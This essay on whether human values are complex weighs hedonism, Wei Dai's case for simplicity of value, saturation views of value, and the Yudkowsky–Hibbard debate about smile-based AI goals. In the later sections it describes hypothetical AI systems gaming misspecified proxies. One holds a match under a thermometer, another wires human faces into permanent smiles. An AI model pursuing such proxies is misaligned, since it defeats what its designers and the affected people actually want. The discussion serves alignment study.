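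Suppose that goodness is identical to some natural property. To find out which one, we would have to work out what the concept of goodness refers to and then investigate the world. We could know exactly how pleasure feels without having done either.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that pleasure is specially exempt from doubt. The hedonist can still say that we are more certain about pleasure than about anything else, and Carlsmith accepts that our convictions about pleasure, and even more about pain, are unusually strong. But someone can be very certain that pleasure is good without being at all certain that it is the only good.

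Lukas Gloor, who doubts that there is any objective morality, argues that the "goodness" we find in pleasure is under-defined. Calling pleasure good might mean only that, other things being equal, it is unobjectionable and we often come to want it, which hardly anyone disputes. Hedonists also claim that failing to value a pleasure is always a mistake, that no state of mind without pleasure is desirable in itself, and that more pleasure is always better than less. Gloor thinks that introspection supports only the modest claim, because the stronger ones concern how we should treat pleasure in every situation, and we can't discover that by noticing how a hot bath feels. Giving up everything else for hedonium would be justified only by the stronger claims.

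Gloor reports that he wouldn't work hard even to earn millions of years of happiness for himself. That example proves little by itself, since a hedonist can call him imprudent. He also gives a case that is harder to dismiss, in which two people promised each other unending love, lost touch for eleven years, and searched for a decade until each concluded that the other had died. They are now in queues for separate experience machines, a few kilometers apart. If you say nothing, they will be reunited sooner, but with simulated versions of each other. Gloor doesn't insist on one answer, though he expects that even some hedonists would hesitate. Introspection doesn't help decide, because the simulated reunion would feel at least as good as the real one.

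A hedonist also has to explain what pleasure is, and the answer may affect whether pleasure has value in itself. Broi (2026), in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, starts from the common view that every state of mind is ultimately either a physical state or a functional one, which consists in its causes, effects and structure. He argues that the state underlying pleasure is essentially motivational and that it motivates us, among other things, to continue or repeat the pleasure itself. If pleasure has no other feature that makes it valuable, its value would depend on this desire-like attitude, roughly as a friend's value to you depends on your trust in her as well as on what she is like.

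That would be a serious problem for hedonism, because if a desire-like attitude is what makes pleasure good, the same kind of attitude could make truth, freedom or friendship good. Broi, who credits this inference to Shelly Kagan, thinks that people who believe pleasure is intrinsically valuable may do best to deny that its felt quality reduces to anything physical or functional. But he warns that pleasure's value would then seem to be non-natural, which brings back Carlsmith's question of how we could ever detect it. Hedonists may have an easier reply. Broi allows that the underlying state could have features besides its power to motivate, and a hedonist can say that one of those makes pleasure good.

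Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), two of the best-known living hedonists, admit in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* that they haven't settled what pleasure is. They discuss the idea from neuroscience that pleasure is a "hedonic gloss" the brain adds to various sensations. If the gloss is one particular feeling, as sweetness is one particular taste, they would have to explain why only this feeling has value, even for people who don't want it. If it is whatever feeling we want for its own sake, they are back to defining pleasure by desire. They are also unsure whether pain is negative pleasure, since the brain seems to process the two quite differently. If pleasure and pain are distinct, even a hedonist has two basic values and needs a way to weigh them against each other.

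### Whether evolution explains the other values away

The evolutionary history that Yudkowsky uses to predict many separate values also gives hedonists a reason to distrust those values. If natural selection would have given us a belief whether or not it was true, holding it is poor evidence that it is true. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. It doesn't undermine arithmetic, because ancestors who miscounted would have been worse at surviving. But the philosopher Sharon Street has pointed out that having only true moral beliefs brings no similar advantage.

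Singer and de Lazari-Radek use an evolutionary argument against the belief that we have special reasons to favor ourselves and our families. We would expect natural selection to produce something like this belief even if it were false. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, who together would carry, on average, as many of his genes as he does. But sacrificing your own interests to help strangers seldom spreads your genes. Singer and de Lazari-Radek conclude that selection does not explain our belief in impartial benevolence, and that we probably grasp its truth by reason.

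A hedonist can extend their method to the things that simple utopias leave out. An animal that was content to imagine eating would have starved, so selection would have favored an attachment to reality. Animals that stopped striving after their first success would have lost out to rivals that continued, and those that never tried anything new would have missed better sources of food. Our ancestors would have benefited from caring about reality, striving and novelty even if none of these was good in itself. On this account, the feeling that something is missing from a universe of hedonium is an inherited aversion to conditions that used to be dangerous.

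But selection explains our high opinion of pleasure just as well. Broi remarks that it is hard to see how pleasure could have evolved if it did not help guide behavior. An animal that felt pleasure but was indifferent to it would have gained nothing from the feeling. So if an evolutionary explanation discredits our belief that contact with reality is good, it also discredits our belief that pleasure is good, and the argument leads to skepticism about value rather than to hedonism.

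A hedonist might answer that we know the goodness of pleasure directly, however we came to believe in it. But this answer repeats the claim about direct acquaintance. The evolutionary argument therefore singles out pleasure only if the argument from acquaintance works, and Carlsmith's objection gives us good reason to doubt that it does.

She might instead point out that selection doesn't explain why we should care about a stranger's pleasure as much as our own. This is a better answer, but it defends only impartiality. Singer and de Lazari-Radek themselves say that the principle of benevolence doesn't specify what is good in itself, and that if only autonomous action had intrinsic value, the principle would require concern only for moral agents. They turn to the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick to support the further claim that only conscious experiences have value. Sidgwick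 asked readers to think about what is ultimately desirable, and believed they would come to agree with him. A reader can do this carefully and still want truth as well as pleasure.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek consider their argument about benevolence persuasive but not decisive. The argument is weaker when extended to reality, striving and novelty. They favored a principle that natural selection did not seem to explain, but a hedonist who relies on the goodness of pleasure has no such principle.

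### What hedonists can say about human psychology

The evolutionary argument assumes that people value reality, striving and novelty, since otherwise there would be nothing to explain away. A hedonist who makes it therefore still has to address the complexity of value as a claim about human psychology.

She can accept it and remain an ethical hedonist, but then the best future would override much of what people want. Carlsmith tells a story about Phoebe, a physicist who is close to a prize-winning theory, loves her family, and has signed a notarized statement refusing to enter an experience machine. Her neighbor Allan, who came to hedonism through philosophy, drugs her in her sleep and puts her in one. Her life there contains more pleasure and less pain, and her family can't tell that an android has replaced her. Another neighbor, Wendell, sees everything and wants to take an axe to the machine.

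Hedonists have many practical reasons to condemn Allan. People who act like him will often be wrong about what makes others happy, and a society that tolerated them would be frightening. But these reasons would be much weaker for a superintelligent machine that could accurately predict what makes people happy and how others would react. A hedonist who accepts that human values are complex would then have little reason to object if the machine treated everyone as Allan treated Phoebe.

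Alternatively, she can argue that informed people would drop their other values. She might say that evolution built us to pursue rewarding experiences, and that careful thinkers will eventually recognize these as what they were after all along. Gloor finds the idea intelligible but doesn't believe it. We could just as well say that evolution built us to reproduce, and few people would accept reproduction as their real goal. Many people say they care about a loving family or understanding the universe. The hedonist has to explain why these goals are mistaken, or not really theirs.

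Hedonism is not very popular among academic philosophers, even though they know the arguments for it. Carlsmith has described optimal pleasure about as sympathetically as anyone could, and he still isn't a hedonist. A hedonist can reply that none of these people has felt such pleasure, and that anyone who had would stop caring about anything else. Perhaps they would, but the pleasure might have changed what they wanted, as an addictive drug can, rather than shown them that the other things had never mattered. We would need some way to tell which had happened.

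## The case that values might become simple after reflection

Someone who finds hedonism unconvincing can still doubt that human values are complex. Wei Dai expressed this doubt in *What's wrong with simplicity of value?*, posted on LessWrong in July 2011. He claimed that nobody had shown our values to be complex once we separate them from our habits, but he didn't claim that we value only pleasure or only some other single thing.

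### Behavior and endorsed values

Dai's starting point was a series of posts by the blogger Scott Alexander, who then wrote on LessWrong as Yvain. One of them, *Secrets of the eliminati*, discusses a man who says he doesn't believe in ghosts but won't stay near a creaky staircase at midnight. The post explains both habits by reward and punishment. He keeps saying that ghosts don't exist because it makes him feel intelligent and modern, and he avoids the staircase because staying near it frightens him. The habits have separate causes, so they needn't agree. If someone pointed out the conflict, he would presumably stand by his disbelief and call the fear a nuisance.

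Dai suggests that if our actual values are the ones we would endorse in reflective equilibrium, much of what now looks like human value could be like the man's fear, mere behavior that we would discard after enough thought. The evolutionary history in *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why people have so many drives, but not which of them we would endorse.

Alexander's later essay *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018) describes one way that a value could become obsolete. Before antibiotics, about a tenth of city-dwellers had syphilis, which killed up to 20% of those infected and often disfigured the survivors. People had good reason to avoid partners who might carry it. Alexander suggests that this practical concern hardened into a belief that sexual purity matters in itself. Good protection and easy treatment have made the concern much weaker, but someone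 who values purity for its own sake might not notice. If she learned the history, she might drop the value, and a few dozen discoveries like this would leave her with far fewer values.

This possibility weakens the argument from simple utopias at step 3, where our rejection of a world is supposed to reflect our values. One commenter asked Dai whether he at least agreed that a safe superintelligence would need complex goals, since most simple ones lead to futures we wouldn't want. Dai asked how he could know that without knowing what he wants. He accepted that there might be no simple goal he would give today to a machine about to take over the world. But that could just mean he needed more time to think and would eventually choose a simple one.

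### Tracing boredom to its source

Another comment asked whether Dai would really discard boredom, which Yudkowsky had listed among the most important human qualities. Dai thought that he might, and explained how:

1. He certainly has boredom as an emotion and a behavior. That alone is no reason to turn it into a preference, and he sometimes wishes he didn't get bored so easily.
2. He is still reluctant to accept a future in which nobody gets bored and everyone enjoys the same thing over and over. When he looks for the source of this reluctance, he finds an aversion to triviality, meaning things that look too easy or lack challenge.
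3. When he asks why he should mind things being easy, the only explanation he can think of is that it "probably has to do with signaling". Disliking easy things shows other people that he is someone who likes challenges.
4. He doesn't want to base his actual preferences on that.

Dai also thought "discard" was the wrong word. In his view, we start with intuitions and have to create preferences out of them, so we need a reason to adopt each value, and lacking a reason to drop it isn't enough.

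The third step is the weak point. Dai offers the signaling explanation as a guess, and people are bad at guessing why they prefer what they do. Participants in Johansson's experiment fluently explained choices they had never made, and an explanation that discredits a preference can be as mistaken as one that supports it.

EA Global's *Intrinsic values* (2018), a talk about things people value for their own sake, describes a test that might help, in which you imagine a thing without its effects and ask whether you still value it. If hyperinflation meant that money could buy nothing, most people would stop caring about it, so they value it only for what it can buy. You could test Dai's explanation by imagining that nobody could ever find out whether you like challenges. If the trivial future now seems fine, he is probably right about you. If it still seems bad, impressing people isn't your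 reason for rejecting it.

Signaling might still explain how you came to have the attitude, but what causes an attitude is different from what it is about. Parents love their children partly because natural selection favored parents who did, but few would say they love their children for the sake of their genes. Dai would need a further argument to show that we should give up preferences with unflattering origins.

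Other people examine a similar feeling and endorse it. *Complexity based moral values* calls wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centers, revolting because it is so simple and banal, and counts this reaction as part of morality. Dai's result therefore applies to Dai, and perhaps to many others, but it doesn't show that the intuition is empty for everyone.

Another example from the discussion of that post fits Dai's argument well. People would generally respect someone who spent a lifetime happily breaking codes, even though the happiness came from what one participant calls "some really difficult nonsense". If people admire difficulty even when nothing worthwhile comes of it, their admiration looks more like a response to a display of ability. A task can also be difficult without being complex. Hash functions, which scramble data in ways that are easy to compute and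 very hard to reverse, tend to be simple. A person who kept the aversion to triviality might therefore be content with an endless supply of hard puzzles, which a short program could generate.

A more serious problem is how much Dai's method removes. The same comment had raised sympathy for other conscious people and the wish not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent. Dai answered that if he thinks about these for long enough, it becomes unclear why he might want to keep them either. But the same reasoning could remove pleasure. We can say little about why we should turn our liking for pleasure into a preference, except that pleasure feels good, which is another intuition. If every value needs a reason from somewhere else, none will qualify, and we end up with no values rather than simple ones. If some intuitions qualify without a reason, someone who keeps only one of them has to explain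 why the others don't.

Reflection might also rank our values without removing any. A later commenter disapproved of reading funny websites when there was a novel to write, but stopped minding once a good bit of the novel was done. The commenter had objected to the websites only because they got in the way of the novel. Many of the cases that make our desires look like mere behavior could be similar conflicts between things we value. With more time and resources these conflicts would become rarer, and we might endorse more of our desires than we do now.

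Greenberg and Ace, in an essay on Spencer Greenberg's life philosophy, describe people who put their most important value above everything else and neglect the rest. In Greenberg's experience, these people often become unhappy and produce less of what they value. He thinks effective altruists are particularly prone to this. These are one person's observations of people who have not reached reflective equilibrium, but they suggest that someone can sincerely believe she has one overriding value and be wrong.

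### Whether simplicity is improbable

Defenders of complexity can reply that Dai puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Of all the values an agent might have, only a few are simple and make no reference to particular things in the world. One commenter argued that humans could have one of those few only if something had built them to follow a clean set of goals, and that human brains are instead full of accidental complexity. On this view, expecting so much data to reduce to a short summary is like expecting the air in a room to form a regular grid in one corner. The commenter saw no more reason to take simple values seriously than to think that the future should contain a perfect replica of their 1995 self.

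Dai asked why all that complexity should be relevant. Some people with Tourette syndrome curse involuntarily, and some people become addicted to gambling more easily than others. A full description of human brains would include these facts, but hardly anyone would include them in a description of what humans value. Defenders of complexity still need to argue that much of the remaining detail belongs in that description of values, even for people who would reject that detail on reflection.

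The comparison with air supports Dai. Listing the position and speed of every molecule in a room would take an enormous amount of data, but for many purposes the temperature, pressure and volume are enough. Whether a complicated system has a short summary depends on what the summary is for. Reflection is also partly a search for general principles, so its results are unlikely to resemble a random draw from all possible values. Another commenter made the related point that much of mathematics is simple, and that someone would have to argue that minds are different.

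These arguments remove the presumption that our considered values are complex, but they don't show that those values are simple. Counting possible values can't settle the question, because we don't know how reflection selects among them.

Dai also disputes step 5 of the argument, which relies on the failure of every simple standard tried so far. He points out that an enormous number of goals are simple enough to write by hand. If we count as simple any goal that fits in 100 bytes, there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible strings, which is more than 10²⁴⁰. Most of them aren't working programs, but people have examined only a minute share of the rest. However, philosophers began with the standards that seemed most promising, such as pleasure and the satisfaction of desires, so those failures are stronger evidence than the failures of the same number of randomly chosen goals would be.

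A machine might also need complicated instructions even if our values were simple. One commenter imagined asking an AI for a cheeseburger and expecting it not to burn down the world or kill the neighbor's dog for meat. To meet that expectation, the AI would seem to need to know a great deal about people. Dai suggested penalizing the machine for letting anything consequential except the cheeseburger cross some geographical boundary. Whether that would work or not, he thought what he really wants could be less complex than the information an AI needs to solve one problem while leaving everything else unchanged.

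### The choices inside a simple theory

Utilitarianism is among the simplest theories that people seriously defend, but it leaves a lot undecided. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) discusses many "free variables" in consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes. These are choices that the general theory leaves open and about which people's intuitions conflict. LessWrong's *Moral divergence* uses the paper to describe how widely scholars disagree about them.

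A commenter on Dai's post listed several of them:

- Do two identical copies of a happy mind count twice?
- If a program stores its reward as a number, does storing a number ten times as large make it ten times as valuable?
- If we gradually remove a mind's memory and intelligence, how quickly does its moral importance fall?
- Should we maximize total happiness, average happiness or something else?
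- How do we compare worlds that contain infinitely many people, when rearranging the same people can change the answer?

Changing one of these answers can greatly change which future is best. For example, a universe of hedonium is an excellent outcome if identical copies count separately, but it may have negligible value if they don't.

Dai replied that this makes human values complex only in the sense that all values are. It doesn't show that human values are much more complex than those of a pleasure maximizer, the claim he took "Thou Art Godshatter" to be making. He granted that it might still show that programmers are unlikely to get human values right by writing them in directly.

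He thought even this was uncertain. Someone who already has firm intuitions about which form of utilitarianism is correct might do better to work out its details than to pursue coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should determine what humanity would want if people knew more and thought further, and then act on it. The commenter objected that many utilitarians had spent sixty years on such questions without producing a theory precise enough to program. Dai answered that until recently they had little reason to be that precise, that some of the problems were new, and that science might help to identify pleasure and pain.

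The commenter's best point was that small doubts add up. If a theory requires ten independent choices and you have a 90% chance of getting each one right, your chance of getting all ten right is about 35%. With twenty choices, it falls to about 12%. Dai asked whether someone who has no intuition about a choice could treat this as indifference rather than uncertainty, in which case they couldn't get it wrong. Indifference is plausible for a few obscure cases, but not for whether copies count, which could decide what happens to most of the universe.

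### Values that defend themselves

The commenter also expected much of the complexity of our values to survive reflection, because many values are self-defending. Someone who loves variety will judge the prospect of losing that love by her current values, dislike the repetitive life that would follow, and decide not to change. The wish to protect the people we love is also self-defending, since few parents would agree to stop caring about their children even if it made them happier. The commenter added that these values seem hardly more arbitrary than a version of hedonism detailed enough to answer all the questions about copies and infinities.

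Another commenter pointed out that beliefs, too, can lead people to keep them, and that this is little reason to hold them. A conspiracy theorist, for example, may treat all contrary evidence as part of the conspiracy. This is a good objection to the claim that a value is justified because it leads people to keep it. But Dai defined our actual values as the ones we would endorse after reflection, so a defender of complexity only needs to predict which values would survive. If the love of variety leads people to keep it, they will still have it after reflection, whether or not they should.

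The prediction is less certain under Dai's version of reflection, in which we build preferences from intuitions and need a reason to include each one. Until we accept a love of variety as a preference, it can't rule anything out. A preference for simplicity can also be self-reinforcing, because someone who strongly prefers simple moral theories will tend to see each additional value as a flaw and resist becoming a person who tolerates such flaws.

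### Where reflection starts

A commenter raised this problem, treating reflective equilibrium as the result of repeatedly modifying yourself without restriction. The commenter would start by strengthening the safeguards against simplifying values, while Dai would start by weakening his, so they could end up with very different values. A stupid person who did the same would "just end up someplace stupid".

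Dai had a milder process in mind, based on Yudkowsky's description of morality as "renormalizing intuition". We have intuitions about particular cases, about how to resolve conflicts between them, and about how to turn them into general principles, and we use each kind to correct the others. Dai agreed that people could diverge under this process too, simply by thinking, if they began with different intuitions about how to resolve conflicts.

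*Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the philosopher Agnes Callard and the economist Robin Hanson's podcast Minds Almost Meeting, shows how this can happen. Callard imagines that she loves buying dresses and also wants space in her bedroom. Discovering that these desires conflict doesn't tell her which should take priority. She might appeal to some higher value, but then she would be leaving that value unquestioned. Hanson replies that buying a lot of clothes is a strategy rather than a value. This resembles Dai's distinction between behavior and value, and Callard could reasonably ask who decides whether something is a strategy or a value.

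People also differ in how much they care about simplicity. Carlsmith compares moral philosophy to fitting a curve to points, where the points are our intuitions. Some philosophers accept a worse fit to get simple and elegant principles, and others don't. Two people with identical reactions to every simple utopia could therefore reach different conclusions. One might treat her dislike of hedonium as an error, while the other might add variety and truth to the values in her theory.

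If there were moral facts for the curve to match, one of these trade-offs might be more accurate than the other, but Carlsmith questions why we should assume that our intuitions are evidence of such facts. One of Dai's commenters suggested that people might stop preferring simple values once they understood how easily complicated things can seem simple to us, and that the usual arguments for simple explanations apply to facts, not values. This explains away the preference for simple values, much as Dai's account of boredom explains away the opposing preference. Neither explanation shows that careful people would all abandon the preference in question.

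Yudkowsky accepted part of this. According to the summary of his essays in *Rationality Reading Group* (2016), he argued that we can reflect only with the minds we already have and that no argument would persuade every possible mind. He expected more agreement among humans because they share most of their psychology. Dai thought that shared drives were not enough, since people with the same drives can disagree about which ones to endorse. Another commenter reasonably asked Dai for examples of reflection making people's values diverge. Philosophers have disagreed about hedonism since Plato, but this is weak evidence about what they would conclude after full reflection, because none of them has finished reflecting.

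If people's values do diverge after reflection, "human values are complex" could be true of Yudkowsky and false of someone who would sincerely settle on hedonism however long she thought about it. Dai concluded that defenders of complexity might have to stop saying that such a person is objectively mistaken about her own values. They could still say that her plans would be bad by their own values.

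If people ended up with different values after reflection, someone designing a machine to serve everybody could face a very long list of values, even if each person's were short, and would also need a way to settle conflicts between them. Dai has since written that getting everyone to agree would require at least a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, with a method so convincing that people accept its results. He also regards morality as largely a status game, which people rarely admit because admitting it lowers their status. This resembles his explanation of his own dislike of easy things. If he is right, concern for status would affect how people reflect as well as the intuitions they begin with.

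## Whether rejecting a simple outcome implies complex values

Suppose that we are right to reject the simple utopias and that no amount of reflection would change our minds. It is still unclear what follows, because people use "our values are complex" for three different claims:

- We value more than one thing for its own sake.
- The shortest program that computes how good a world is would be long.
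- The best possible future would look complex, with many different things in it.

Rejecting hedonium directly supports the first claim, because it shows that pleasure isn't all we value. Most of us also think pleasure is good, so we value at least two things. The other two claims don't follow. Someone who valued only pleasure and knowledge would have two values, and if both had short definitions, those values could be described briefly.

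A single value can also require a long description. A collector might care only about how many copies of one particular novel exist. A program that computes his values would have to contain the novel's full text, but his ideal universe would still be tiled with identical copies of the book.

The length of a description of someone's values depends on how the values combine as well as on how many there are. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) considers someone choosing between products on 24 criteria, such as price, safety and beauty. If each criterion contributes separately to the total, the chooser needs only 24 weights. But Heylighen points out that the criteria may not just add up. If every pair also needs its own weight, that adds 276 weights, and if every possible combination needs one, the total is over 16 million. Shoppers want most of these things as means to other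 things, so we can learn little about terminal values from the example, but the arithmetic is the same for Frankena's list of goods.

### A short rule that rejects tiling

Let the value of a world be the sum, over kinds of experience, of the square root of the resources spent on each kind:

V = √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃ + …

Here x₁ is the number of units used for the first kind of experience, x₂ the number used for the second, and so on. Suppose you have 100 units, and every experience requires at least one. Using them all to repeat one experience gives the world a score of √100, or 10. Dividing them equally between two kinds gives 2 × √50, or about 14, and producing a hundred different kinds with one unit each gives 100. The first unit used for a kind adds 1 to the total, while the hundredth adds only about 0.05.

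Anyone who judged worlds by this rule would reject a universe of hedonium and the endlessly replayed experience for the same reason. The rule can be stated in one line, so rejecting tiled universes doesn't show that our values are complex in the sense of having a long description.

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, develops a theory of this type. The theory arranges kinds of experience on a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its position and a small area around it. As near-duplicates accumulate, each adds less light than the one before, and no position can exceed a certain brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness of the landscape, leaving aside bad experiences, which the theory counts separately.

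Defenders of complexity can reply that "kind of experience" needs a long definition. If a hundred otherwise identical blissful minds each think of a different number, and that counts as a hundred kinds of experience, the square-root rule gives their world the full 100 points, though it is hardly less tiled than before. To avoid this, the definition has to group experiences that differ only in the number being thought of, but still separate falling in love from proving a theorem. MacAskill suggests features that might distinguish kinds, including emotional tone, sensory type, content and duration, but doesn't say how to turn them into distances on the landscape. For now he treats the landscape as a mathematical device for getting plausible results, and leaves open whether some independent notion of similarity could support it.

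We could say that two experiences differ to the extent that a description of one doesn't help shorten a description of the other. This definition is short, but by this standard two screens of random static differ enormously. The best universe might then contain vast numbers of minds, each blissfully watching its own static, and most people who reject hedonium would probably reject that too.

So the reply is good, and at least one obvious short definition fails. But the argument is now about how much information we need to say which differences matter. Our rejection of tiling shows that some do, but it doesn't show how long the definition has to be.

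### Complex values with a nearly uniform future

In 2010, a year before he questioned whether our considered values are complex, Wei Dai argued that complex values can lead to a simple outcome. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus an overriding wish to fill the universe with orgasmium. While the alien has no means of doing this, he is hard to tell apart from anyone else. If the alien passes his values to a superintelligent AI, the universe becomes very simple, even though his values are at least as complex as ours.

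Dai thought something like this might be true of us. We want many things, but someone with the resources of a galaxy could easily satisfy most of those wants. The few that are harder to satisfy would determine what most of the universe looked like.

For example, suppose there are ten goods, such as friendship, art and knowledge. Each gives one point per unit of resources up to ten units, and nothing after that. Pleasure gives 0.1 points per unit without limit. Someone with 100 units will spend them all on the ten goods. Someone with a million units will spend 100 on the ten goods and the other 999,900 on pleasure, so 99.99% goes to hedonium. The split would be the same even if defining the ten goods took a thousand pages.

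An AI that valued pleasure but none of the ten goods would spend everything on pleasure and score 100,000 out of a possible 100,090, a loss of less than 0.1%. Dai suggested that if our values have this form, we could get almost everything we want from an AI that has only the few values that keep growing, and programmers might be able to write those by hand. He wasn't sure our values have this form, and his suggestion assumes that the scores for different values are added together. If the score for pleasure were multiplied by the score for the ten goods, the same AI would score zero.

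A person with the values in this example would think a universe of hedonium almost perfect. So if we are right to judge such a universe far worse than it could be, pleasure does not have this role in our values, though something else still might. For example, you could reject hedonium and still be delighted with a universe of identical happy towns, each full of friendship, art and discovery.

There is one valid inference from a complex outcome to complex values. Suppose that V has a short program, and that another short program lists all the possible worlds, of which there are finitely many. We can then write a third short program that goes through the list, computes V for each world, and prints the one with the highest score. In symbols, with K for Kolmogorov complexity and w* for the best world,

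K(w*) ≤ K(V) + K(list of possible worlds) + a constant

So if the best world has no short description, then either our values or the list must be complex.

This is hard to use in practice, because a world can look endlessly varied and still have a short description. Similarly, LessWrong notes that the desire to survive leads to innumerable actions and subgoals. The list of possible worlds may also be complicated, since any real future has to start from the present arrangement of stars and people. And the program would take far too long to run. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes a version of Kolmogorov complexity that counts only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps and amount of memory. By that measure, a short rule could pick out a best world that takes a lot of information to describe.

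### What each case can test

Unlike ordinary life, the hedonium world has no variety, no relationships and no contact with reality, and perhaps no memory. Rejecting it shows that pleasure is not enough, but not which of these other things we value.

The replayed experience is a better test because it removes only variety. The experience itself can be rich, with friends, music and difficult problems. If you would want it once but not forever, you care about variety. The case of the mind that falsely believes it has made a discovery tests whether you care about contact with reality. That mind can have a different false triumph every day, so a lack of variety would not explain why you reject its future.

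Someone who rejects all three worlds has good reason to think that she values pleasure, variety and contact with reality. Those are only three values, but we can't infer from the cases how long it would take to define them. For instance, a mathematician might prove a theorem without knowing that someone else proved it last year. Her proof is real, but she wrongly believes she was first, and we can't infer how much that matters from someone's rejection of a universe of imaginary discoveries.

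The molecular smiley faces example can't even show how many things we value, because a proxy can fail to track its target however simple the target is. If you want a warm room and reward a machine for a high thermometer reading, the machine may hold a match under the thermometer. This can happen even though temperature is a single physical quantity.

Heylighen discusses the smiley faces together with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it their target. For example, institutions that judge scientists by how many papers they publish tend to get more papers but worse ones. He thinks human values are complex, but his better reason for thinking so is that realistic decisions depend on a vast number of interacting variables.

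### The exchange with Hibbard

Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about the smiley faces by email in June 2006. Hibbard's proposal was more careful than the example suggests. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he wanted machines to care about people as a mother cares about each of her children. He warned against reducing the machines' values to one number, such as average human happiness, because a machine might then benefit from the deaths of unhappy people.

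Yudkowsky had criticized the proposal in a draft book chapter, comparing it to a story about the US Army. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it seemed to work perfectly. But they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize cloudy weather. (Yudkowsky later said he had never found an original source for the story.) He expected a network trained on human smiles to go wrong in a similar way and accept the molecular pictures.

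In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard objected that he had never suggested using a network like the Army's. He said anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognized human expressions better than people do. He had also revised the proposal in 2004 so that the machine would keep relearning what human happiness is, with people's agreement as its reward. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

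Yudkowsky (2006) answered that a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, would also have learned to detect clouds. We call this stupid only because we know what the programmers wanted. In a second reply, Yudkowsky distinguished the ability to tell two things apart from the ability to classify them. A superintelligence could easily tell a molecular smiley from a living face, just as a simple program can tell any two photographs apart by comparing their pixels. Deciding which of them counts as a smile requires a rule, and many rules fit the training examples. If the examples are a few smiling people, some frowning people, cats and boats, "smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit them equally well. The number of candidate rules is immense, because there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels and each way of dividing them into smiles and non-smiles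 is a different rule.

Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was a better description of what he wanted. But he noted that people mostly agree on classifications, which is how they understand one another. An intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with human classifications will learn to agree with them, and hardly anyone thinks a molecular smiley is a human being.

Hibbard was right that a capable machine could learn a human category without anyone writing down a definition. Heylighen argues that language models now learn human values from their training text, including values that people could never state explicitly. This doesn't make the values simple, because a model may need billions of numbers to store what it has learned. But it does mean their complexity might be less of an obstacle than it seemed when the only option was to write them out by hand.

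In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky adds that the plan would fail even if the machine had exactly the right concept of a smile. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. Under the revised version, it would mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "yes". Hibbard could answer that he wanted the machine to pursue people's long-term happiness, and that their smiles were only evidence of it. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) returns to the problem and describes how to develop utility functions (formal measures of how good an outcome is) that express human values.

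In the exchange, only Yudkowsky's claim that the boundary of "smile" depends on our purposes bears on complexity. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but someone designing a machine to make people happy would want to exclude her. The machine therefore needs information about what we want, but it might not need very much. The words "on the face of a living person" exclude both the painting and the molecular smileys. Excluding the wired faces requires a further condition, and the emails don't help us decide whether there are many more conditions or only a few.

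### Why goodness seems simple

Yudkowsky also tried to explain why Hibbard found the right answer so obvious. When we judge a strange case, such as a molecular smiley, we draw on many things we care about but notice only the verdict. In a later Arbital article, he extended this to goodness in general. The brain does a complicated calculation, but we experience the result as a single quantity, so a thing's goodness feels like a plain fact about it, as its color does.

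Yudkowsky thinks the boundary between good and bad happiness is far more irregular than the one between red and blue objects, so an AI would need many more examples to learn it. On this account, asking an AI for the good kind of happiness seems simple to us. LessWrong describes the temptation to yell, "Just do normal high-value X, dammit, not weird low-value X!" We also expect the AI to learn the difference from a few examples, as it could with red and blue objects.

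Grammar works similarly. Native English speakers notice at once that "a wooden old table" sounds wrong, but most could not state the rule for adjective order. A full account of English grammar takes well over a thousand pages, though using the grammar feels effortless to native speakers.

The comparison makes Yudkowsky's explanation plausible and gives us a good reason not to trust the feeling that goodness must be simple. It isn't evidence that goodness is complex, because simple calculations can also produce simple feelings. When you put a hand in bathwater and feel that it is too hot, you are responding mainly to its temperature. The explanation also limits what we can learn from our reactions to simple utopias. If we notice only the verdict when we reject hedonium, we can't tell by introspection whether few or many considerations produced it.

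### What repeated failures add

The remaining argument is that many simple proposals have failed. LessWrong concedes that no central demonstration shows that every simple proposal must fail, and relies partly on the fact that most strings can't be compressed. The failures are also evidence, but how strong they are depends on how well people have searched for a simple proposal that works.

Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that our values are simple or complex. Let q be the chance that, if they were simple, someone would already have proposed the right rule. After every proposal has failed, the probability that our values are simple is

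(1 − q) / (2 − q)

If q is 90%, the failures reduce the probability from 50% to about 9%. If q is 40%, they reduce it only to 37.5%.

Counting proposals exaggerates q if they share a flaw. Forethought gives an example. One world, called Variety, contains a vast number of very different people whose lives are all very good, though some are slightly better than others. Homogeneity contains equally many people, all of them exact copies of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks that Variety is better, but two principles that almost all prominent theories of population ethics accept imply the opposite:

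1. Raise everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person. Some people gain and nobody loses, so the new world is better than Variety.
2. The new world has the same number of people at each level of well-being as Homogeneity, so the two are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

If MacAskill is right about the two worlds, a large family of theories fails for the same reason, because they are all based only on how well off people are and not on how similar their lives are. Their failure is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens. *The Reified Referent* objects to his judgement on the grounds that a change can't make a world better if no individual gains from it. But anyone who uses the rejection of tiled universes to argue for complexity has to agree with MacAskill.

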